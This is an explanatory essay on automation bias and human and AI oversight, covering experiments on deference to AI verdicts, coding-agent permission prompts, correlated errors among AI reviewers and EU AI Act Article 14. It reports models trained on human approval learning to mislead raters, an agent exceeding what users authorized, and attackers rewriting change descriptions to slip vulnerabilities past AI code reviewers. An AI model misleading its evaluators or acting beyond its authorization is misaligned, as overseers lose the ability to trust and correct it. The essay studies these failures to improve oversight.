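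These participants don't seem to have overestimated the AI. About four-fifths reported noticing mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at 19%, slightly above the true rate of 17%. They gave these estimates after the task, so they may have trusted the AI more while doing it. But if they believed the same during the task, they followed many wrong verdicts despite knowing roughly how often the AI failed.

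The effect also continued after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the pictures of the same type, while people who had never used it misclassified 6%. They could no longer save effort by deferring to the AI, so they had probably learned from its verdicts what a diseased sample was supposed to look like. A rule about when to check doesn't account for this kind of learning, which could make a person's later checks less independent of the AI than they appear.

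### When people resist the AI

Some researchers think that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies of people working with AI recommendations, many of which came with explanations. The studies that found strong bias often recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a realistic version of their own job, the bias was weaker or absent. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice.

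This is a fair criticism of experiments with mazes and film questions. People who care about the outcome may well check more. But the studies with weaker bias differed in expertise, motivation and task familiarity all together, so we can't tell which of these protected people. The treasurer filing a club's real accounts has the motivation of an expert at work but not the knowledge, so neither the online workers nor the experts are a close match.

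Experts can also be misled on familiar work. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 30 physicians interpreted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

Romeo and Conti also discuss three studies that found no automation bias, including one with 124 police officers. The participants accepted recommendations that matched what they already thought and were skeptical of the others. When a person asks an AI whether their own work is correct, approval is the answer that matches what they hope or believe. People could therefore resist an AI that contradicts them and still accept its approval when their work is wrong.

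Some people also reject good advice, as the clinical officers in Nairobi often did. In a study of 9,000 people that Romeo and Conti describe, those who knew least about AI were the most reluctant to follow it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most had the best balance. A little familiarity with AI could therefore make its approval more persuasive. But people who reject an AI's verdict don't necessarily check it either. A treasurer who distrusts chatbots may ignore their objections and file faulty accounts without checking them against the bank statements.

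### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning costs almost nothing, and it works if it raises a person's estimate of the chance of an error enough to make a check worthwhile. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with the tissue pictures. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of picture that the AI always got wrong:

| Experiment | What participants learned | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was switched off |
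|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: 198 adults | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3: 243 adults | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | Same warning, but no AI to use | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment is weak evidence that stating the error rate works better than stating the equivalent accuracy, although the researchers conclude that it does. The averages are consistent with their conclusion, but the two groups did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted part, and the "80% correct" group fell short of significance.

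The clearest support for warnings comes from the second experiment, where errors fell by more than a third. Yet the same warning made almost no difference in the third experiment while the AI was on. Weighted by experiment size, the average reduction across the two is about 8 percentage points, which leaves most of the harm in place. After the researchers switched the AI off in the third experiment, the warned group again made fewer errors than the unwarned group, but not significantly fewer.

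Where the warnings worked, they seem to have made people more accurate, not just more cautious. In the first experiment, for example, people made about as many errors as before on the pictures that the AI got right. The participants had no medical expertise, so non-experts benefited. But the researchers recorded only answers, which don't show whether people looked at the cells more carefully or just overruled the AI more often.

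Warnings also didn't make this AI worth using. In the third experiment, people in both groups with AI averaged nearly four errors in 60 pictures, while those without it averaged about two. People were better at the task than the AI, so the best advice would have been to ignore it.

### Extra checking that didn't improve decisions

Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, measured how much people checked, which the tissue experiments couldn't do. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it failed to recognize an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening pages about the applicants, and the software logged every page they opened.

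One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in a group that received only basic instructions. In the second task, the averages were 14.8 and 8.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. The warned group also opened significantly more interview transcripts in the second task. Because this group was both told about errors and instructed to check, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two messages.

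The extra checking did not produce significantly better choices. In the first task, the warned group chose 4.39 of the five suitable applicants on average and the basic group 4.10. In the second, the figures were 4.39 and 4.46. The scores were already high, which left little room for improvement. People who opened more pages chose better in both tasks, but they may have been more careful or more capable.

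The warned group also rated their own decisions higher (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72). Two of the four questions behind this rating were about whether they had considered all the information or accepted the assessments unchecked, so the rating partly reflects the checking itself. Still, checking more could make people more confident even if they catch no more errors.

A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment. They also expected to answer questions about their reasoning. They reported feeling more responsible, but they opened 10.5 detailed pages in the first task, not significantly more than the basic group, and their choices were no better.

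This one experiment, with about 30 people in each group, is too little evidence for Romeo and Conti's conclusion that accountability doesn't reduce automation bias. The confidence interval for the first task runs from 3.9 fewer pages to 8.2 more, so the instruction might have worked as well as the warning. Kupfer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who were accountable for their overall performance checked automated advice more. To explain their own result, they point to other studies in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome.

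### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which requires some independent judgement. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people judged whether defendants were guilty. Those who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own opinion were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

The effect on overall accuracy is less clear. In a study of radiologists and cardiologists covered by the same review, seeing the AI's recommendation first improved diagnostic accuracy but also made wrong recommendations more harmful. When doctors decided first, some stuck too firmly to their original diagnosis, and others became complacent after the AI agreed with them.

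Another experiment asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals. Some decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others received it only on request. Taken together, people in these three groups were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than people who were given explanations. According to Romeo and Conti, people did about equally well under both approaches when the AI was right, but Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the three methods also reduced reliance on correct suggestions. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, the improvement came partly from people being more cautious about all suggestions. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most, and participants generally preferred the systems that required less effort.

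Deciding before consulting an AI gives little protection against approval, because a person who asks an AI to check their work has already decided. In the self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, everyone chose first, and almost nobody changed their answer after the AI agreed. Deciding first is also less useful to novices, whose first answer may be little better than a guess. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which less confident people sought more advice. If approval makes a novice more confident, it could remove a reason to ask someone else.

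### Explanations

The highlighted route in the maze experiments helped people with no special training, because anyone can see whether a line goes through a wall. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall also proves that the exit is correct, so people could check the AI's answer by checking its reasoning. Few explanations work this way. A chatbot can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis, and someone who reads only those reasons has not checked the diagnosis independently.

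In the other studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, explanations often failed to help people recognize mistakes, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Complicated explanations were hard to process, and very simple ones could also mislead. In a study of 92 radiologists, colored maps showing where the AI had found something suspicious improved accuracy when the AI was right, but tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists may have focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Such maps are little help when the AI wrongly approves something, because they don't show the problems it missed.

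For non-experts, the best explanations would probably point to something outside the AI that they can check. For example, a chatbot that approves the treasurer's accounts could give the year-end bank balance it expects, so that the treasurer can compare it with the statement. The maze results suggest that people would be more likely to make this comparison if it were easy, but the experiments recorded only participants' final answers, so they didn't measure checking directly.

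### AI that withholds uncertain answers

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI does less harm if it says nothing when it is likely to be wrong. The study included 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. Each clinician read the cases of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three.

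The clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw a prediction for every condition. For the rest, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, showing the message "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians had to confirm that they understood this message to mean neither that the patient had the condition nor that the patient didn't. The table covers the conditions for which the AI's prediction was, with few exceptions, wrong:

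| Treatment decisions | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented most of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean the condition was absent, despite the explicit instruction. The AI still displayed its other predictions for the same patient, so clinicians may also have stopped looking after settling on one of those conditions. This resembles the prescribing experiment, in which students who had just dealt with a false warning often missed the dangerous medicine.

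The comparison with no AI is weaker because the patients without AI always came first, so fatigue could explain some of the later missed treatments. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to them. Withholding a prediction was no better at preventing missed treatment than showing a wrong one.

The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so their system withheld every wrong one. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were likely to be wrong, and would sometimes show a wrong one without warning. People who had seen it withhold other predictions might find those mistakes more convincing.

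Clinicians with less training seemed to benefit most from having the AI's predictions withheld. Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. Withholding the predictions recovered 13 of those points for the first group but only 2 for the physicians. However, both groups still left about 10 percentage points more of the conditions untreated than they did without AI. Accuracy rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in their work, compared with 2 among those who had. The study was too small to test these differences formally, and clinicians who had used the tools also tended to be older and were more often physicians.

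The clinicians did rate the patients as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred. In a hospital, that might lead them to order another test or ask a colleague, but the experiment offered neither option. A message that named a specific next step, such as a blood test for heart failure, might work better than one that only returns the decision to the clinician.

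## What happens when many people rely on the same AI checks

The hospital clinicians who tested an AI's predictions each made decisions about nine patients. A popular AI checker reviews work for millions of people, and at that scale total errors can fall even if people almost stop checking.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people submit 1,000,000 items (tax returns, prescriptions or changes to a program), and 50,000 of them are faulty. Without AI, people check 60% of the items and catch half of the faults in those they check. They then get an AI that catches 90% of the faults. It approves the other 5,000 faulty items along with all the sound ones, and people check only 10% of what it approves.

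| | Faulty items people receive | Share people check | Faults people catch | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50,000 | 60% | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| AI, and people check less | 5,000 | 10% | 250 | 4,750 |
| AI, and people check as before | 5,000 | 60% | 1,500 | 3,500 |

The share of items that people check falls by five-sixths, yet 86% fewer faults get through. A much less accurate AI would still help, as long as it missed less than about 74% of the faults. At that rate, about 35,000 faults (50,000 × 0.74 × 0.95) would get through, the same number as without the AI.

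If people kept checking as before, they would catch another 1,250 faults but have to check about 478,000 more items, or roughly 380 for each extra fault. In the treasurer example, a novice took 30 minutes to check an item, and a missed fault took up 20 hours. At those rates, people would spend about 190 hours checking to save 20, so most of the checking they gave up was no longer worth doing.

### Faults that are not a random selection

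The example assumes that the AI misses an ordinary mix of faults, but the faults it misses may also be harder for people to see. If people caught only one in ten of these faults in the items they checked, 4,950 would remain instead of 4,750. The AI would still help about as much as before, but going back to checking 60% of the items would remove only 250 more faults instead of 1,250. The remaining faults may also be worse than average, though they would have to be about seven times as harmful as the others to cancel out the improvement.

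Alternatively, the AI may miss the same kinds of fault for everyone. Suppose there are 100 kinds of fault with 500 cases each, and the AI always catches 90 kinds and never catches the other ten. It still misses 5,000 faults. Without AI, people would have caught 150 cases of each kind. With AI, they catch 25 cases of each kind the AI misses, or five if those faults are hard to see. Even five would be enough to alert everyone else, but only if the people who find them report them and somebody notices the pattern.

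The cost rule leaves out this benefit because it counts only the loss that a check saves the person making it. A check can therefore be a waste of time for one user but worthwhile for all users together. An organization could get much of the benefit cheaply by paying experts to check a random sample. If the experts examined 1% of the approved items and caught 80% of the faults in them, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one case of any given kind of fault.

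Attackers could undermine the calculation more, because they can look for faults that the AI approves and use them against everyone who relies on it. If they tested their items on the AI first, every item would get past it, and people would catch only 5%. About 32,000 such items would bring the total back to 35,000. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review tools by repeatedly rewriting the descriptions that accompany code changes until the tools let the changes through.

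### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents provide some real figures to compare with the invented ones. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and for a long time it asked for permission first by default. Its request implies that the command is right for the job, and the user is supposed to check. Many users are experienced programmers, but those who can't read the command get the same prompt.

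Users accept 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't show that people have stopped checking, because if 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, so they don't approve everything, though they may reject a plan just because they want something different.

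To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI reviews each command instead of the user. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

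| | AI blocked the command | AI allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The AI blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused 13.6%. The testers refused 5% of the 116 commands that the AI missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, we would expect them to have refused about 16 of the 116, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap (p < 0.01). This supports the suspicion that the faults an AI misses are also harder for people to catch. A tester and the AI together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the AI alone.

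The experiment measured refusals, so a tester who approved a command may have read it without recognizing the danger. But testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They can't have become less knowledgeable in that time, so they probably paid less attention. Or the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

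Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model judged the harm.

Anthropic had earlier tested the AI check on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorized, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning tidy a proposed code change, hasn't authorized a command that overwrites its history. Anthropic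 advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

People also turn off approval prompts by choice. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security newsletter article, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Heavy users may differ from people who try it a few times, so experience may not explain the whole increase. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, so they may have replaced routine approvals with occasional checks of their own choosing. Someone who turns off prompts they were approving without reading loses very little checking, but they need another way to notice trouble.

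### How developers review an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least once a week. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They usually gave it small tasks and checked the result at the end.

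Even then, they often took shortcuts. Some reviewed the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming that the agent had followed the plan. Some accepted the code if it passed its tests, including tests the agent ran itself. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to the amount of code agents produce, rather than laziness. This is fair, but the agent writes both the plan and the summary, so reading them is not independent verification.

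The developers were most like non-experts when they worked in unfamiliar areas. One said of libraries they had never used, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer would get the highest score on a measure of information sampling. But someone who has just learned a language probably catches few errors, and this developer may have judged the code by its polished appearance because they didn't know enough to evaluate it.

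Developers also checked more when the stakes were higher, as the cost rule predicts. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration, while another approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Careful review also took more work with agents. Developers found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it, and after asking the agent for a correction, they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

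These accounts from experienced users in 2025 show what people accept in place of checking. They include no comparison group working without agents, so we can't tell from them whether agents reduced checking.

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, instead examined finished work, using 4,022 pull requests with code written by agents. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of a program. They found at least one security smell in 38.9% of the pull requests. A smell is a pattern that often indicates a weakness but doesn't prove there is one. More than four-fifths of the smells concerned the software's supply chain, meaning the outside code and tools it depends on.

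The most serious smells were almost all passwords or keys written directly into the code, where anyone who can read it can steal them. People, rather than agents, had added 67.6% of the real ones. Automated and human reviews together missed 81.1% of them before the changes went in. Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may have become less vigilant. That is possible, but reviewers also miss passwords in code that people write alone, so only a comparison with similar projects that don't use agents could show a decline in vigilance. The 81.1% figure also doesn't measure how often developers skipped checks.

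### Is a second reviewer independent?

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. But a second reviewer who relies on the same AI may skip the same checks. Even an independent second reviewer helps little if both check few items. In the opening example, each person checks 10% of the approved items and catches half of the faults in them, so adding a second person working independently would reduce the number of missed faults only from 4,750 to about 4,510.

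Two people who know about each other may check even less. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag, and just as likely to follow its wrong directions. Each crew member may have expected the other to check, but the errors alone don't show how they divided the checking.

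A second AI doesn't get tired or leave the work to a colleague, but it may have the same blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that two reviewers miss, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and, for reviewers with equal error rates, 1 if they always make the same ones. Here is what the formula gives for 50,000 faults and two AI reviewers that each miss 10%:

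| Correlation between their mistakes (ρ) | Share that both miss | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 1,625 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 3,020 |
| 1 | 10% | 5,000 |

The middle rows use correlations from real models. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models with downloadable weights whether factual claims were true, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between any two models' mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one test set, but the correlation between their mistakes was 0.56. At that level, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. A second opinion from such a model still exposes some mistakes, but agreement between the two is much weaker evidence than it looks. One developer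 interviewed gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

Choosing a model from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more mistakes, but in Hossain and colleagues' experiment the leading models were about as correlated across companies as within one. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. That rate also depends on each model's accuracy, and a model that differs more may also be less accurate.

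Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong and appear to share a mistake. If two models each get 5% of the answers wrong, independently, and 3% of the key is wrong, their errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key had little effect, but they used weaker models, which were wrong more than a third of the time. A few errors in the key matter much more for a model that is wrong 8% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which found that two different kinds of AI judge went wrong in the same places, also lists unstated conventions and disagreement between human raters among the possible reasons. Strong models probably do share blind spots, but 0.56 may overstate how many.

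A weaker reviewer can add more than a strong one if its mistakes are different. Hossain and colleagues calculated that six leading models gave about as much information as two independent ones, and that adding five weaker models raised this to almost four. Yet on one of the two test sets, a majority vote of all 11 models was slightly less accurate than a vote of three strong ones (91.5% compared with 93.3%), because the weaker models also made more errors. People could also be valuable reviewers, even if they are less accurate than the AI, because their mistakes may be different. In the permission experiment, the testers found hardly any of the commands that the AI had missed, but they were clicking through prompts, and a careful expert might have done much better.

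### Reviewers who see the first verdict

A second reviewer is also less independent if it starts from the first one's conclusions. Liu and Gao tested this with AI reviewers that looked for security flaws in 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. A conventional analysis program supplied notes about each function, and in some conditions the researchers replaced these notes with false ones. The false notes were either assurances that a missing safety check was present or alarms that an existing check was missing.

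False assurances reduced the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models often looked for the check, found it and rejected the alarm. They had the code and could have verified assurances in the same way, but they disputed assurances much less often. Similarly, the medical students in the prescribing experiment looked up medicines far more often after a false warning than after a missing one.

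Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The most promising instruction worked on the first set of functions but failed on a later one. Checking each note separately against the code, then telling the model which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

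Designers can also keep the first verdict away from the reviewer. The AI reviewer in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the reviewer worse at catching unauthorized actions. Designers can apply the same principle to people by having them decide before they see the AI's verdict.

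Even an objection can give false reassurance. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis (2026)*, two AI tools reviewed 12 vulnerable code changes, and each blocked ten. The paper's own tool identified the real flaw in all ten that it blocked, but the other did so in only four. In one case, a reviewer blocked a change because of how it displayed secret values, when the real flaw let users reach other people's projects. If a developer corrected the display and then received approval, the serious flaw would remain, but the record would suggest that the review process had worked.

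### Training AI on the approval of people who can't check

People's judgements also shape AI systems. Developers often show raters several answers, ask which is best and train the model to produce more like the one they chose. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one, they reward both.

To see why this matters, suppose that raters approve every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. If a is the share of answers that are correct, then

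approval rate = a + (1 − a) × f

If a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 80%. The rate would rise to 85% if the model were right 70% of the time. It would also rise to 85% if the model were no more accurate but its wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 62.5% of them. The training signal is the same in both cases. If raters caught every mistake, only greater accuracy would raise the approval rate.

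In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval for reading questions and programming tasks, then had people evaluate the answers with limited time. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people approved more of the wrong answers. Those models are now old, but the same problem can arise with newer ones. A more capable model could reduce it by being right more often, or worsen it by making mistakes that fewer people can detect.

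The experiment measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not whether they checked less. Someone can check an answer carefully and still reward a mistake if their checks catch few errors. The programmer in the Stanford study, for example, tested that a signature worked, but it was insecure. In that case, asking raters to check more would do little to improve the training signal.

Newer training methods often replace human raters with AI judges, which are cheaper and often more accurate, and keep an example only when enough judges agree. Hossain and colleagues found that ten such judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If the judges tend to make the same mistake, a large majority can approve a wrong answer, which then enters the training data as a good example. A model trained on it might repeat the mistake and could later serve as a judge itself. This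 last step is a plausible risk, but Hossain and colleagues studied the votes and did not observe it.

Shared mistakes can also distort evaluations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set to the other. For one type of question, 79% of samples showed a significant difference when they counted every vote as separate evidence, compared with 52% when they counted each pair of answers once. For mathematics, the two methods disagreed in at most 2% of samples, so the distortion varies a lot with the subject.

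A consistency test can expose some shared errors without an expert or an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards passes the test, and so do two models that make the same consistent mistake.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

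The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products.

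People who are aware of a bias may still fail to check the AI's answers. In the experiments with tissue pictures, people followed many of the AI's wrong verdicts even though they could estimate its error rate fairly well, and warnings had mixed results. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also describes how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of something. A regulator could more easily test whether overseers catch planted errors, as Anthropic did with its testers.

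Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and migration work. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who only countersigns the first one's decision adds little. But if both see the same AI match before they look at the faces, they may still make the same mistake.

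As of December 2026, none of these Article 14 duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the new dates cover the part of the Act that contains the duties for high-risk systems.

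Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices, duties for developers of general-purpose models and most of the transparency rules. The AI literacy duty is the most relevant to checking. It covers organizations that supply or use AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. It originally required them to ensure their staff knew enough about AI. Since the July amendment, they have only had to take measures to support their staff in learning about it.

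Even after Article 14 takes effect, it will probably not cover a general chatbot that approves a sports club's accounts or a coding agent that asks a beginner for permission to run a command, because neither is a listed high-risk use.
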